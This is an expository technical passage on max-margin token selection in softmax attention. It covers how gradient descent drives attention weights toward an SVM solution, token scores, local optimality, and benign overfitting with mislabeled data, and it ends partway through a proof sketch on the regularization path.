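# Max-margin token selection: which tokens gradient descent makes softmax attention choose

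## The attention model, the softmax and margin maximization

Max-margin token selection is a pattern in how attention layers learn. In a transformer, the network design behind current language models, an attention layer combines information from different tokens, the pieces of an input. Under gradient descent, the layer's weights can keep growing without limit while their direction converges. As they grow, the layer puts nearly all its attention on a single token in each input. Since 2023, a series of theorems has identified the final direction as the solution of a support vector machine (SVM), the classical method for separating two groups of points with the widest possible gap between them.

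The theorems predict which token, or piece of the input, a trained attention layer will select and what direction its weights will point in. They take as given the training set, the optimizer and a fixed vector that turns the layer's output into an answer. *Margin Maximization in Attention Mechanism* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) gave the first such predictions in terms of SVMs, for a layer with one trained vector. Later that year, *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) extended them to a one-layer transformer.

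*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal, 2026) studies a task in which a model must find the one earlier token that correlates with the last token, then copy the token that came after it. Language models do something similar when they pick up a pattern from their prompt. In experiments on a simplified attention model with a squared-error loss, the weights grew and turned toward a max-margin separator, although many other outcomes had seemed possible, including ones where the weights stay finite. The accompanying proof covers only runs whose training loss goes to zero and requires further technical conditions.

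### The model

Each token is a vector x of d numbers, and the T tokens of an input form the rows of a matrix X. The query z is another vector, representing the position that receives information from these tokens. It is one of the tokens in self-attention and comes from outside the input in cross-attention.

The layer computes a key Kᵀx from each token x and takes its dot product with the transformed query Qᵀz. This gives the token's logit, xᵀKQᵀz. Many authors, including those of *A Geometric Theory for Nonequilibrium Transformer Dynamics* (2026), call this number the attention score, but we use "logit" to avoid confusion with the token score, which measures something else. K and Q enter the logit only through their product, so we can define W = KQᵀ and write the logit as xᵀWz. According to *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models* (2026), almost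 all theoretical studies of transformer optimization train this single merged matrix. Training K and Q separately favors a different direction, but training W gives the cleanest theory.

The softmax then turns the logits a₁, …, a_T into positive weights that add up to one:

sₜ = exp(aₜ) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(a_T)).

The softmax weights depend only on the differences between logits. If one token's logit exceeds another's by 1, its weight is about 2.7 times as large; if the difference is 10, it is about 22,000 times as large. No finite difference makes the smaller weight exactly zero. Multiplying W by a positive constant multiplies every difference by that constant, so as the constant grows, the weight on the token with the highest logit approaches 1. The direction of W therefore determines which token gets the most weight, and for a given direction, a larger norm concentrates more of the weight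 on that token.

What the layer passes on is an average of the tokens' values under these weights. The basic theorems fold the value matrix and the final readout into one vector v, the value head, so that each token contributes the single number vᵀx. The whole model is

f(X, z) = vᵀXᵀ softmax(XWz).

The training set has n inputs with labels Yᵢ equal to +1 or −1, and the training loss is

L(W) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(Yᵢ · f(Xᵢ, zᵢ)),

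where ℓ is a decreasing function such as the logistic loss ℓ(u) = log(1 + e⁻ᵘ). A prediction with the right sign and a large size gives a small loss. Gradient descent lowers L by repeated steps W(t+1) = W(t) − η∇L(W(t)), with a step size η.

In the basic theorems, v is fixed while W is trained. Tarzanagh and colleagues explain in the second paper that they fix v because a sufficiently flexible head could drive the training loss to zero by itself, and we would then learn nothing about attention from the result.

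### One trained vector in place of a matrix

The first paper simplifies the model further by training a single vector p, so that the logit of a token with key k is kᵀp. Such vectors are used in practice. Image and text classifiers often append a trainable [CLS] token whose attention gathers information from the rest of the input, and prompt-tuning adapts a trained model by training a few such vectors. The vector p also has only d entries, compared with d² in W, so its training path can be drawn in the plane when d is 2.

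Little is lost, thanks to a lemma of Tarzanagh and colleagues. Suppose every input has the same query u. Then the logits XWu depend on W only through the vector Wu, which plays the role of p. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to W is g uᵀ, where g is the gradient with respect to p. Take a step of size η/‖u‖² on W and look at what happens to Wu:

W(t+1)u = W(t)u − (η/‖u‖²) g uᵀu = p(t) − ηg = p(t+1).

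This is exactly a step of size η on p. If the matrix starts at W(0) = p(0)uᵀ/‖u‖², then W(t) = p(t)uᵀ/‖u‖² at every later step, and anything proved about the path of p holds for the path of W. (The paper writes W transposed, so its formula has the two vectors in the other order.)

The assumption of a shared query matters more than the choice of starting matrix W(0). Any part of W(0) that maps u to zero does not affect the logits and never changes, so its share of W's direction vanishes as the rest of W grows. But when inputs have different queries z₁, z₂ and so on, one matrix must produce all the vectors Wzᵢ, and no single vector p can replace it. The second paper handles that case directly.

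### A running example

One small input is enough to show most of what the theorems predict. It has label +1 and three tokens, with keys at positions that Tarzanagh and colleagues use for an illustration:

| Token | Key | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 0 |
| B | (1, 0) | 1 |
| C | (−0.1, 1) | 5 |

A token's score is its label times the value head's output, Y·vᵀx. Keys and scores can vary freely, even though both come from the same token, because they can depend on different coordinates. Let the tokens be A = (0, 0, 0), B = (1, 0, 1) and C = (−0.1, 1, 5). The fixed matrix diag(1, 1, 0) produces the keys by keeping each token's first two coordinates and setting the third to zero, while the value head v = (0, 0, 1) uses only the third. With a label of 1, changing C's last entry from 5 to 0.5 makes B the best token without changing any key. With a label of −1, the entry would need the opposite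 sign to give the same score. If the matrix were the identity, the third coordinate would also enter the logits, and keys and scores could no longer vary separately.

At p = (0, 0) all logits are zero and each token gets a third of the weight. The output is (0 + 1 + 5)/3 = 2 and the logistic loss is about 0.127. If all the weight went to C, the output would be 5 and the loss about 0.007. The loss would be 0.313 with all the weight on B and 0.693 with all of it on A. Putting all the weight on C would therefore give the lowest loss, but no finite p achieves that, because A and B always keep some weight. The loss can approach 0.007 only if p goes to infinity.

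### Logistic regression as the precedent

Logistic regression, a much simpler model that classifies a point x by the sign of wᵀx, can also have a loss that keeps falling as its weights grow to infinity. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) derives the direction in which these weights diverge, and the attention theorems are modeled on this result.

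We multiply each data point by its label, so w classifies point n correctly when wᵀxₙ > 0. The data are linearly separable if some vector w* classifies every point correctly. The loss is Σₙ ℓ(wᵀxₙ), and its gradient is Σₙ ℓ′(wᵀxₙ)xₙ. The dot product of this gradient with w* is negative for every w, because each ℓ′ is negative (ℓ is decreasing) and each w*ᵀxₙ is positive. The gradient is therefore never zero at a finite w, so the loss has no finite minimizer. Gradient descent pushes the loss to zero and the norm of w to infinity.

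For classification only the direction w/‖w‖ matters, and usually infinitely many directions separate the data perfectly. Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent ends up at one of them, the hard-margin SVM solution:

minimize ‖w‖ subject to wᵀxₙ ≥ 1 for every n.

Fixing the norm of w at 1 and maximizing the margin, which is the smallest wᵀxₙ, gives the same direction. The preference for this direction comes from the algorithm, since the loss has no margin term. Such a preference is called an implicit bias.

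The exponential loss ℓ(u) = e⁻ᵘ shows why gradient descent favors the max-margin direction. Its negative gradient is Σₙ exp(−wᵀxₙ)xₙ, so each point xₙ has weight exp(−wᵀxₙ). If the closest point has wᵀx = 10 and another has wᵀx = 20, the closest point's weight is about 22,000 times as large. Late in training, the gradient therefore comes almost entirely from the closest points, the support vectors, and the direction of w approaches that of a sum of them with nonnegative coefficients. This is the condition that characterizes the SVM solution. The same argument applies to the logistic loss because it has the same exponential tail.

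The direction converges slowly. Soudry and colleagues show that w(t) equals ŵ log t plus a remainder, where ŵ is the SVM solution and the remainder stays bounded for almost every dataset. The loss falls like 1/t, but the error in direction shrinks only like 1/log t. Halving that error requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. This gives a reason to keep training when the loss already looks negligible. In *Position*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) treats it as a prediction that one can check on real networks: the normalized margin should still rise after the training error reaches zero.

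The limit does not depend on the starting point or on the step size within the usual bounds, as *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) points out. For losses with a finite minimizer, the starting point does matter. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression at the Edge of Stability* (2023) finds that gradient descent converges to the same direction, at the same 1/log t rate, with constant steps too large for the older analysis. The limit does depend on the algorithm, and Soudry and colleagues warn that adaptive methods such as Adam have a different bias.

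This literature often uses two idealizations of gradient descent. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, so the weights follow a smooth curve instead of jumping. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) states the logistic-regression result for gradient flow. The regularization path involves no steps and instead tracks the lowest-loss weights with norm at most R as R grows. In logistic regression on separable data, gradient descent and both idealizations converge to the max-margin direction, but this is not guaranteed for attention.

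### What changes in attention

Whereas logistic regression separates classes of inputs, the attention SVM separates tokens within each input. Its weights must give the chosen token in every input a logit at least 1 higher than that of any other token in the same input. An input with T tokens therefore supplies T − 1 constraints, compared with one per data point in logistic regression. The input's label affects these constraints only through the token scores, which determine which token should be chosen.

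The exponential tail now comes from a different place too. In the first paper Tarzanagh and colleagues allow loss functions with no exponential in them, including the correlation loss ℓ(u) = −u. In logistic regression that loss would ruin the result, since its gradient is the same everywhere and w would simply march toward the average of the data points. In attention it does no harm, and the running example shows why. With ℓ(u) = −u, the amount by which the loss exceeds its floor is

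5 − f = 5s_A + 4s_B.

Once C holds nearly all the weight, s_A is close to exp(−(k_C − k_A)ᵀp), and s_B is close to exp(−(k_C − k_B)ᵀp). The excess loss is then a weighted sum of two exponentials, like the exponential loss of a linear classifier on the two data points k_C − k_A = (−0.1, 1) and k_C − k_B = (−1.1, 1). The coefficients 5 and 4 affect the path but not the limiting direction. So the softmax provides the exponential tail that the loss function lacks, and the data points of the new SVM are differences between keys.

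All of this assumes that C already has the largest softmax weight. Logistic regression doesn't need such an assumption, because the loss is convex and a badly misclassified point contributes a large gradient to w. Soudry and colleagues require that the slope of the loss not approach zero for such points. The softmax violates this requirement because its derivative goes to zero whenever one token holds nearly all the weight, even if that token is a bad choice.

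When p is at (10, 0) in the running example, B holds more than 99.99% of the weight. The logistic loss is 0.313, well above the 0.127 at the origin, yet the gradient has a length of about 0.00002, against 0.13 at the origin. A convex function this flat at one point could not be much lower ten units away, so the loss is not convex in p. An ordinary gradient step from (10, 0) barely moves p, even though a far better token is available.

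In attention, unlike in logistic regression, a run's starting point can therefore affect the limiting direction. In the second paper, Tarzanagh and colleagues find that the same data can have several limiting directions, each the solution of an SVM for a different choice of tokens.

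## Scoring the tokens and writing the separating SVM

A dataset has many possible attention SVMs, one for each way of choosing one token from every input. To predict W's direction, we therefore first have to determine which choice gives the lowest loss.

### The token score

Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, the published version of their first paper, give token t of input i the score

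γᵢₜ = Yᵢ · vᵀxᵢₜ

and call the token with the highest score in its input optimal. Keys, queries and W do not enter the formula. With a fixed value head, anyone can compute every score before training starts.

The score is the value that Y·f would take if attention put all its weight on that one token. For any other softmax weights s₁, …, s_T,

Y·f = s₁γ₁ + … + s_Tγ_T.

This is a weighted average of the scores, so it cannot exceed the highest score γ*. Since the loss function ℓ is decreasing, the input's loss cannot fall below ℓ(γ*). Averaging over the inputs gives a floor for the training loss:

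L* = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(γᵢ*).

As in the running example, no finite W reaches this floor unless every token in the training set is optimal.

To see that only a one-hot softmax comes close, let δ be the gap between the best and second-best scores in an input. Then

γ* − Y·f = Σₜ sₜ(γ* − γₜ) ≥ δ(1 − s*),

where s* is the weight on the best token. An output close to γ* forces s* close to 1. In the running example the scores are 0, 1 and 5, so δ is 4, and an output of 4.9 requires at least 97.5% of the weight on C. For the average loss to approach L*, each input's loss must approach its own floor, so the weight must gather on the optimal token in every input at once. Any W that ranks the optimal tokens first will do this if we multiply it by a large enough constant. Tarzanagh and colleagues state both halves as a lemma in the second paper.

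The lemma holds even if ℓ isn't convex, but the head must be linear, because with a nonlinear head a blend of tokens can give a lower loss than any single token, and attention may then keep several.

Ties weaken the conclusion. If B's score in the running example were 5 instead of 1, the output would be 5(1 − s_A). Minimizing the loss would move weight off A, but the loss would not depend on how B and C shared the rest. When all the tokens of an input tie, the output is constant and that input contributes no gradient.

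Ties are a minor concern when features vary continuously, because a slight perturbation breaks them. But in text, if a word occurs twice and the embedding carries no position information, the two copies are the same vector, with the same score and the same logit under every W. No weights can favor one copy, so it makes sense to treat them as one token and require only that its logit be higher than those of the other tokens. Both papers by Tarzanagh and colleagues include a more general theorem for the regularization path that allows several optimal tokens per input.

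### The attention SVM

Now choose one token in each input, normally the optimal one, and write x̂ᵢ for the chosen token of input i. The attention SVM is the problem

minimize ‖W‖_F subject to (x̂ᵢ − xᵢₜ)ᵀWzᵢ ≥ 1 for every input i and every other token t in it.

Here ‖W‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries of W. The left side of each constraint is the chosen token's logit minus another token's logit.

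When training adjusts only a single vector p, the problem becomes

minimize ‖p‖ subject to (k̂ᵢ − kᵢₜ)ᵀp ≥ 1 for the same pairs,

with keys k in place of tokens. The two forms agree when all inputs share one query u, because the smallest matrix that satisfies Wu = p is puᵀ/‖u‖², whose norm is ‖p‖/‖u‖. Minimizing one norm minimizes the other.

Although W is a matrix, this is an ordinary linear SVM. The logit difference equals the inner product of W with the matrix (x̂ᵢ − xᵢₜ)zᵢᵀ. If we flatten both into vectors of d² numbers, we have n(T − 1) data points that must all lie on the same side of a hyperplane through the origin. Any standard quadratic-programming solver can handle this. There's no offset term because a constant added to all of an input's logits would cancel in the differences.

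The 1 in the constraint sets only the scale of the solution. Replacing it with 10 multiplies the solution by 10 without changing its direction. In the running example, the SVM solution for C gives C only 59% of the softmax weight, although *Optimizing Attention with Mirror Descent* (Julistiono, Tarzanagh and Azizan, 2024) describes the constraint as giving the chosen token a significantly higher softmax probability than the others. Ten times that solution gives C 99.99% of the weight.

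The Frobenius norm makes the solution unique. Suppose two different matrices both met the constraints with the smallest possible norm. Their midpoint would also meet the constraints, because these are linear, and its norm would be strictly smaller, which is a contradiction. Some other norms lack this property, which will matter when keys and queries are trained separately.

### When a solution exists

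The constraints may contradict each other. Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that for almost all datasets they do not, whichever tokens we choose, as long as

d ≥ max(T − 1, n).

"Almost all" means the exceptions have zero volume among all possible datasets, so a tiny random change to the tokens and queries removes them.

For a single input, we look for a vector q = Wz that makes the chosen token's logit exactly 1 higher than every other token's. This is a system of T − 1 linear equations in d unknowns. It has a solution when the T − 1 differences between the chosen token and the others are linearly independent, which generic tokens satisfy once d ≥ T − 1. The T tokens are then the corners of a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional equivalent, and for each corner there is a linear function that is largest there. In fewer dimensions, a token can lie among the others. If it lies halfway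 between two of them, its logit is always the average of those two tokens' logits, so no W can rank it first.

That gives one vector qᵢ for each input, and a single matrix W must map each query zᵢ to its qᵢ. Such a W exists when the queries are linearly independent, which holds for generic queries when d ≥ n. The paper's proof uses induction over the inputs but relies on the same two facts. It also covers self-attention, where the query is one of the tokens.

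The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, it guarantees a solution only if the vectors have at least 9,999 dimensions. A solver may well find one with far fewer, so in practice one has to run it to find out. If no W satisfies the constraints for the optimal tokens, the training loss cannot approach L*. To approach it, the softmax would have to be close to one-hot on every optimal token. That requires a positive logit gap between each optimal token and every other token in its input, and scaling up those gaps would give a W that meets the constraints.

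The theorem's second ingredient fails when inputs share a query, because identical queries are not linearly independent. Suppose two inputs contain the same two tokens but have opposite labels. The better token in one input is the worse token in the other, so p would have to rank each above the other, which is impossible. With two different queries, a matrix W could satisfy both inputs.

For the shared-query model, the first paper by Tarzanagh and colleagues has a feasibility lemma that puts no condition on d, T or n. It assumes that every label is +1, that each input has a single top-scoring token and that the fixed matrix producing the keys has full rank. The value head v then supplies the separating direction. Because every label is +1, a token's score is vᵀx, and because the key matrix is invertible, some p makes every logit equal to the corresponding score. The top-scoring token in each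 input then has the top logit, and scaling p up widens its lead to at least 1. This argument fails when labels have both signs, because the best token in an input labeled −1 is the one with the lowest vᵀx.

### Neighbor tokens and local optimality

Most of the SVM's constraints usually have some slack. Those that hold with equality determine the solution, which has the form

W = Σ λᵢₜ (x̂ᵢ − xᵢₜ)zᵢᵀ, with λᵢₜ ≥ 0,

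where λᵢₜ can be positive only if token t of input i trails the chosen token by exactly 1. Such tokens are the neighbor tokens. They correspond to the support vectors of an ordinary SVM, and deleting every other unchosen token would leave the solution unchanged. The formula also shows that W has rank at most n, since each input contributes one column vector times its query.

A choice of tokens is locally optimal if the chosen token in every input has a higher score than all of its neighbor tokens. Tokens that are not neighbors can have any score. Unique optimal tokens are always locally optimal because they outscore every other token in their input. Julistiono and colleagues work mainly with locally optimal tokens because this is the more general case.

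In the running example the keys are A = (0, 0), B = (1, 0) and C = (−0.1, 1). If we choose C, the constraints are

−0.1p₁ + p₂ ≥ 1 (C over A) and −1.1p₁ + p₂ ≥ 1 (C over B).

The shortest vector that meets the first constraint is (−0.1, 1)/1.01, or about (−0.099, 0.990). With this vector, C scores about 1.099 higher than B, so the second constraint has slack and A is the only neighbor.

If we choose B instead, the constraints are p₁ ≥ 1 (B over A) and 1.1p₁ − p₂ ≥ 1 (B over C). The shortest vector that meets the first constraint is (1, 0). It also meets the second, with B leading C by 1.1, so A is again the only neighbor. B's score of 1 is higher than A's score of 0, so B is locally optimal even though C has a score of 5.

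If we move C's key slightly to the right, to (0.1, 1), and choose B again, the vector (1, 0) gives B a lead of only 0.9 over C, short of the required 1. The solution tilts to (1, −0.1), where both constraints hold with equality. C is now a neighbor of B, and because C outscores B, B is no longer locally optimal. The switch happens as C's first coordinate reaches 0, so a tiny change in a key can add or remove a locally optimal choice. The table gives all six cases.

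| Key of C | Chosen token | SVM solution | Neighbors | Locally optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.1, 1) | C | (−0.099, 0.990) | A | Yes |
| (−0.1, 1) | B | (1, 0) | A | Yes |
| (−0.1, 1) | A | (−1, −1.1) | B, C | No |
| (0.1, 1) | C | (0, 1) | A, B | Yes |
| (0.1, 1) | B | (1, −0.1) | A, C | No |
| (0.1, 1) | A | (−1, −0.9) | B, C | No |

It may seem odd that a token with a score of 5 can drop out of the comparison. The reason is that its softmax weight shrinks faster than a neighbor's. With C back at (−0.1, 1), move p outward along B's direction, so that p = (R, 0). The output falls short of B's score by

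1 − f = s_A − 4s_C ≈ e⁻ᴿ − 4e^(−1.1R).

The first term comes from A, which lowers the output, and the second from C, which raises it. C's term has the larger coefficient but decays faster. Once R is large, A accounts for nearly all of the shortfall, and the loss falls as p moves further out and reduces A's weight. A gradient descent run that starts far enough out near this direction will keep to it.

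In this example the two terms are equal at R = 10 ln 4, or about 13.9, so "large" means above that value. At R = 10 the pull from C is still stronger, and the tiny gradient at (10, 0) points toward C. Local optimality concerns weights with a large norm, so we can't use it to predict what a run will do nearer the origin.

With C at (0.1, 1), the same calculation along (R, −0.1R) gives 1 − f ≈ e⁻ᴿ − 4e⁻ᴿ = −3e⁻ᴿ. The output is above 1 and falls toward 1 as R grows. Moving outward in this direction raises the loss, so the gradient does not push the iterates that way.

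With several inputs, local optimality is a property of the whole set of choices, one token per input. All inputs share the same W, so changing the choice in one input can change the SVM solution and therefore the neighbors in another. There are Tⁿ sets of choices, so checking them all is practical only for small problems. No checking is needed if every unchosen token is a neighbor whatever we choose, because a locally optimal choice must then outscore every other token in its input, and only the optimal tokens can do that.

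### Optimal for the training loss

In the second paper, Tarzanagh and colleagues describe the optimal token as the one with the highest relevance in its input, and Julistiono and colleagues use much the same words. Relevance here means only the score, which measures how far a token pushes the output toward the training label for a particular v. If the label in the running example changes to −1, the scores become 0, −1 and −5, and A becomes the optimal token even though the input is the same.

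A token's score depends on the label, so it can't be computed at test time. The trained layer ranks the tokens of a new input by their logits, which don't depend on the label. The SVM's weights separate the chosen tokens from the others in the training inputs, but whether they also pick out a useful token in a new input depends on how the data were generated.

*High-Dimensional Analysis of Single-Layer Attention for Sparse-Token Classification* (Barnfield, Cui and Lu, 2025) studies a classification task in which the optimal token can be very different from the tokens that useful attention favors. Positive inputs have a weak signal vector added to a few randomly placed tokens, while negative inputs contain only noise. If v points along the signal, the optimal token in a negative input is the noise token least like the signal. The attention that works for this task instead favors tokens that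 look like the signal, because it has to find the tokens carrying the signal in positive inputs without knowing the label.

Barnfield and colleagues prove that a suitable attention classifier can reach vanishing test error as the number of tokens L grows, with a signal strength that grows only logarithmically in L. The linear classifiers they compare it with need a signal strength of order √L. One of these averages all the tokens, which dilutes a signal present in only a few of them. Two gradient steps are enough to partly align the query vector with the signal.

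A token that carries a shortcut can be optimal. If a spurious feature predicts the training labels and v responds to it, tokens with that feature get high scores. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) reports what looks like a case of this in small transformers, where the shortcut is to attend to the token with the largest value. In one setting, one-layer models ended training with an average of 98.7% of their attention on that token, and none of the runs generalized. In settings where a shortcut had formed and only some runs generalized, those runs put far less attention on the largest token than the others did. This is a correlation measured at the end of training. The paper did not test whether reducing this attention leads to generalization, and it did not compute token scores.

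Some selected tokens seem to carry little content. Many attention heads in language models send most of their attention to the marker that opens a text or to a punctuation mark, a pattern called an attention sink. One explanation is that the sink gives the layer a constant bias, but *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) points out that a head could get the same bias by spreading its attention over many tokens. It shows that in a simplified attention layer, under certain assumptions, gradient flow drives every position's attention onto the same single token. The concentration comes from training through a softmax, so a sharp attention map is weak evidence that the selected token is meaningful.

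### Mislabeled inputs

Theorists have worked out the case of wrong labels in the most detail. Suppose an image of a cat has the label "dog". The patch showing the cat's face has a strongly negative score, and the optimal token is the patch that scores as most doglike under v. Training has to select that patch to approach the loss floor, which could worsen the layer's selection on correctly labeled images and on new ones. Overfitting to wrong training labels is benign if the model still predicts well on new data, and harmful if its predictions suffer.

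Sakamoto and Sato (2024), in *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*, study this question with a fixed value head, as in the basic theorems, though they train a query vector together with the attention matrix. Each input has three kinds of tokens:

- One relevant token equals the signal vector of the true class plus Gaussian noise.
- Several weakly relevant tokens contain a signal scaled down by a small factor ρ. One of these, the confusing token, carries the signal of the wrong class.
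- The remaining tokens are pure noise.

A small fraction η of the training labels is flipped. The relevant token has the highest score in a correctly labeled input and the lowest in a mislabeled one. In a mislabeled input, the confusing token has the highest score as long as its weak signal stands out from the noise.

The outcome depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ√d), where ‖μ‖ is the length of the signal vectors and σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate. Sakamoto and Sato prove two results for large d. If SNR² is well above 1/n, gradient descent reaches a point where the layer fits every correct training label but none of the wrong ones, and has low test error. If SNR² is well below 1/n, it reaches a point where the layer fits every training label, including the wrong ones, and still has low test error. In this second case, called benign overfitting,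 attention selects the confusing tokens in the mislabeled inputs.

The two results depend on which of two opposing effects is stronger for each mislabeled input. The relevant token shares its signal with the correctly labeled inputs of the same class, so training on those inputs increases attention to it. Training on the input's own wrong label decreases that attention, which the layer can achieve by memorizing the input's particular noise. The first effect is stronger when the signal is strong, but when the signal is weak, memorization dominates, and training first suppresses the relevant token and then moves the weight to the confusing one.

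The first result is consistent with the loss lemma, even though the layer ends up selecting the lowest-scoring token in the mislabeled inputs. The theorem shows that training reaches such a point at some finite time, but doesn't establish whether the layer would stay there if training continued, while the lemma and the attention SVM concern the limit.

In the benign case, the layer fits the training set early, but low test error is guaranteed only after a training time that contains the factor exp(1/(n·SNR²)), which is about 22,000 when n·SNR² is 0.1. The attention logit of the class signal grows only like n·SNR² times the logarithm of the training time, so the time it needs to reach a given size is exponential in 1/(n·SNR²). Sakamoto and Sato connect this delay to grokking, the sudden improvement on test data that some networks show long after they have fitted their training data.

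Sakamoto and Sato's harmful case has weaker support. The theorem assumes that SNR² is at least of order d^(−1/4). They argue that chance overlaps between noise vectors dominate the choice of tokens when SNR² is far below d^(−1/2), but they offer this as a remark, not a theorem. The analysis does not cover values of SNR² between those two levels.

They also trained the model on synthetic data with 20 inputs of 8 tokens, 20% wrong labels and σ = 1. These are their three main runs:

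| d | ‖μ‖ | SNR² | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Wrong labels not fitted |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | Benign overfitting |
| 5,000 | 5 | 0.005 | 1.0 | 0.87 | Harmful overfitting |

The middle run overfits even though its SNR² of 0.2 is above 1/n = 0.05. The thresholds hold only up to constant factors, so they can't be applied just by plugging in numbers. In the last run, some mislabeled inputs selected pure noise tokens instead of the confusing token. This happens because, by the definition of the score, the random part of a token's score at ‖μ‖ = 5 and ρ = 0.1 is typically almost three times as large as the confusing token's signal, so a noise token often has the highest score.

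The results on real data are less clear. Sakamoto and Sato took pretrained image and text models, trained only the weights of the final attention layer, and flipped 10% of the labels. On handwritten digits (MNIST), the training loss stayed near zero while test accuracy rose from 88.5% with 20 training examples to 91.4% with 1,000, which looks like benign overfitting. On news topics (AG-news), the training loss was also zero, but test accuracy fell from 83.6% to 77.6% over the same range, which looks like harmful overfitting. They could not set the SNR of these datasets and varied only the number of training examples, n, so matching the results to the theory's regimes is an interpretation of the trend.

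*Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention* (Magen, Shang and colleagues, 2024) trains the value head together with the attention vector p, on simpler data. Each input has one token equal to the clean signal of the input's true class, and the other tokens are pure noise, orthogonal to the signals. There is no confusing token, so the layer can fit a wrong label only by memorizing noise.

They prove that two steps of gradient descent from zero can produce benign overfitting when the SNR is of order 1/√n, given a suitable step size, few wrong labels and a dimension well above n². After the first step, the model fits the correctly labeled training inputs but not the mislabeled ones. The mislabeled inputs then have the largest losses and dominate the second step, after which the model fits them too. With two tokens per input, the theorem guarantees that the noise token in each mislabeled input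 gets at least 97% of the attention. For correctly labeled inputs, the strongest guarantee is only that the signal token gets at least half. In their experiment, with 200 inputs in 40,000 dimensions, attention did concentrate on the signal tokens of correctly labeled inputs.

Magen and colleagues also analyze the max-margin solution directly, with limits on the norms of v and p. In this solution, p approaches the solution of an attention SVM that chooses the signal token in correctly labeled inputs and a noise token in mislabeled ones. Choosing noise tokens is harmless in high dimension because the noise tokens of different inputs are nearly orthogonal. The component of p for each memorized token therefore has almost no effect on other inputs, including new ones, where the component along the shared signal still favors the signal token.

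This max-margin solution overfits benignly if the SNR is at least of order 1/√n. Magen and colleagues prove, for inputs with two tokens, that if the SNR is well below that level, the max-margin solution still fits every training label but misclassifies at least one in sixteen correctly labeled test inputs. In simulations with d = 900, the boundary between high and low test accuracy lay near SNR² = 2.1/n.

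The thresholds in the two papers are of the same order, SNR² ≈ 1/n, but they separate different outcomes. In Sakamoto and Sato's model, the layer ignores wrong labels above the threshold and overfits benignly below it. The max-margin solution of Magen and colleagues overfits benignly above the threshold and harmfully below it. This solution has to fit every label by definition, and it can adjust the value head to do so. Sakamoto and Sato keep the head fixed and follow gradient descent up to a finite time.

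In *Unveil Benign Overfitting for Transformer in Vision*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) proved that a vision transformer trained on correctly labeled data can fit that data and generalize. Magen and colleagues object that without wrong labels one cannot tell whether fitting the data conflicts with generalizing. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) studies training on inputs that an adversary has slightly altered. It bounds the test error on both clean and altered inputs when n·SNR² is at least of constant order and the alterations are small compared with the signal.

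## What the regularization path guarantees

The regularization path does not depend on the starting point of training, because it consists only of the lowest-loss weights under each norm limit R. When training adjusts a single vector p, we write p̄(R) for the lowest-loss p under that limit.

In their first paper, Tarzanagh and colleagues prove that

p̄(R)/R → p*/‖p*‖ as R → ∞,

where p* solves the attention SVM for the optimal tokens. They call this limit the global max-margin direction. The theorem requires a single optimal token in every input and an SVM that has a solution. Apart from that, the scores can be anything. The second paper proves the same statement for the matrix W, with the Frobenius norm as the limit on size. (If K and Q are limited separately, the nuclear norm takes its place.)

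On every bounded interval, the loss function ℓ must be strictly decreasing, and its slope must be bounded and change at a bounded rate. Bounded intervals are enough because Y·f always lies between the lowest and highest token scores. The logistic, exponential and correlation losses all qualify, and so does the nonconvex loss 1/(1 + eᵘ). Convexity isn't needed because late on the path each output is very close to its optimal score, and a smooth loss is nearly linear over such a short range.

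The proofs also assume that the loss's slope stays away from zero, which is slightly stronger than requiring the loss to be strictly decreasing. For example, the loss −u³ is strictly decreasing but has zero slope at u = 0. An input whose optimal score is exactly 0 would then contribute an excess loss proportional to the cube of the misplaced weight, and the limit direction could be different.

### Why the largest margin wins

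For a vector p, let g be the smallest logit gap between an optimal token and any other token in the same input, across the training set. Suppose g is positive, and let qᵢ be the total softmax weight on the non-optimal tokens of input i.

In every input, each non-optimal token has at most e⁻ᵍ times the weight of the optimal one, so qᵢ ≤ T·e⁻ᵍ. In the input with the smallest gap, one non-optimal token has exactly e⁻ᵍ times the weight of the optimal token. The optimal token has the highest logit, so its weight is at least 1/T, and therefore qᵢ ≥ e⁻ᵍ/T in that input.

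Moving weight qᵢ off the optimal token lowers Y·f by at least δqᵢ and at most Δqᵢ, where δ and Δ are the smallest and largest score gaps between an optimal token and another token in its input. If the slope of ℓ has a size between c₁ and c₂, the training loss satisfies

(c₁δ/nT)·e⁻ᵍ ≤ L(p) − L* ≤ c₂ΔT·e⁻ᵍ.

The factor 1/n appears on the left because the input with the smallest gap is only one of n in the average.

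Now move outward along a direction with margin m. At norm R the smallest gap is mR, so the excess loss is of order exp(−mR). The scores affect only the constants in front. Let M = nT²c₂Δ/(c₁δ) be the ratio of the two constants. A direction with margin m₁ is sure to have a lower loss than one with a smaller margin m₂ as soon as

R > ln M / (m₁ − m₂).

With margins of 1 and 0.9 and M equal to a million, this happens by R = 138. If Δ were a thousand times larger, the radius would rise only to 207, because it depends logarithmically on the score gaps.

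The theorem follows in two more steps. Let m now be the SVM's margin, the largest possible. The minimizer p̄(R) has a loss no higher than that of the point at norm R in the SVM direction, where the smallest gap is mR. Combining the two bounds gives

g(p̄(R)) ≥ mR − ln M

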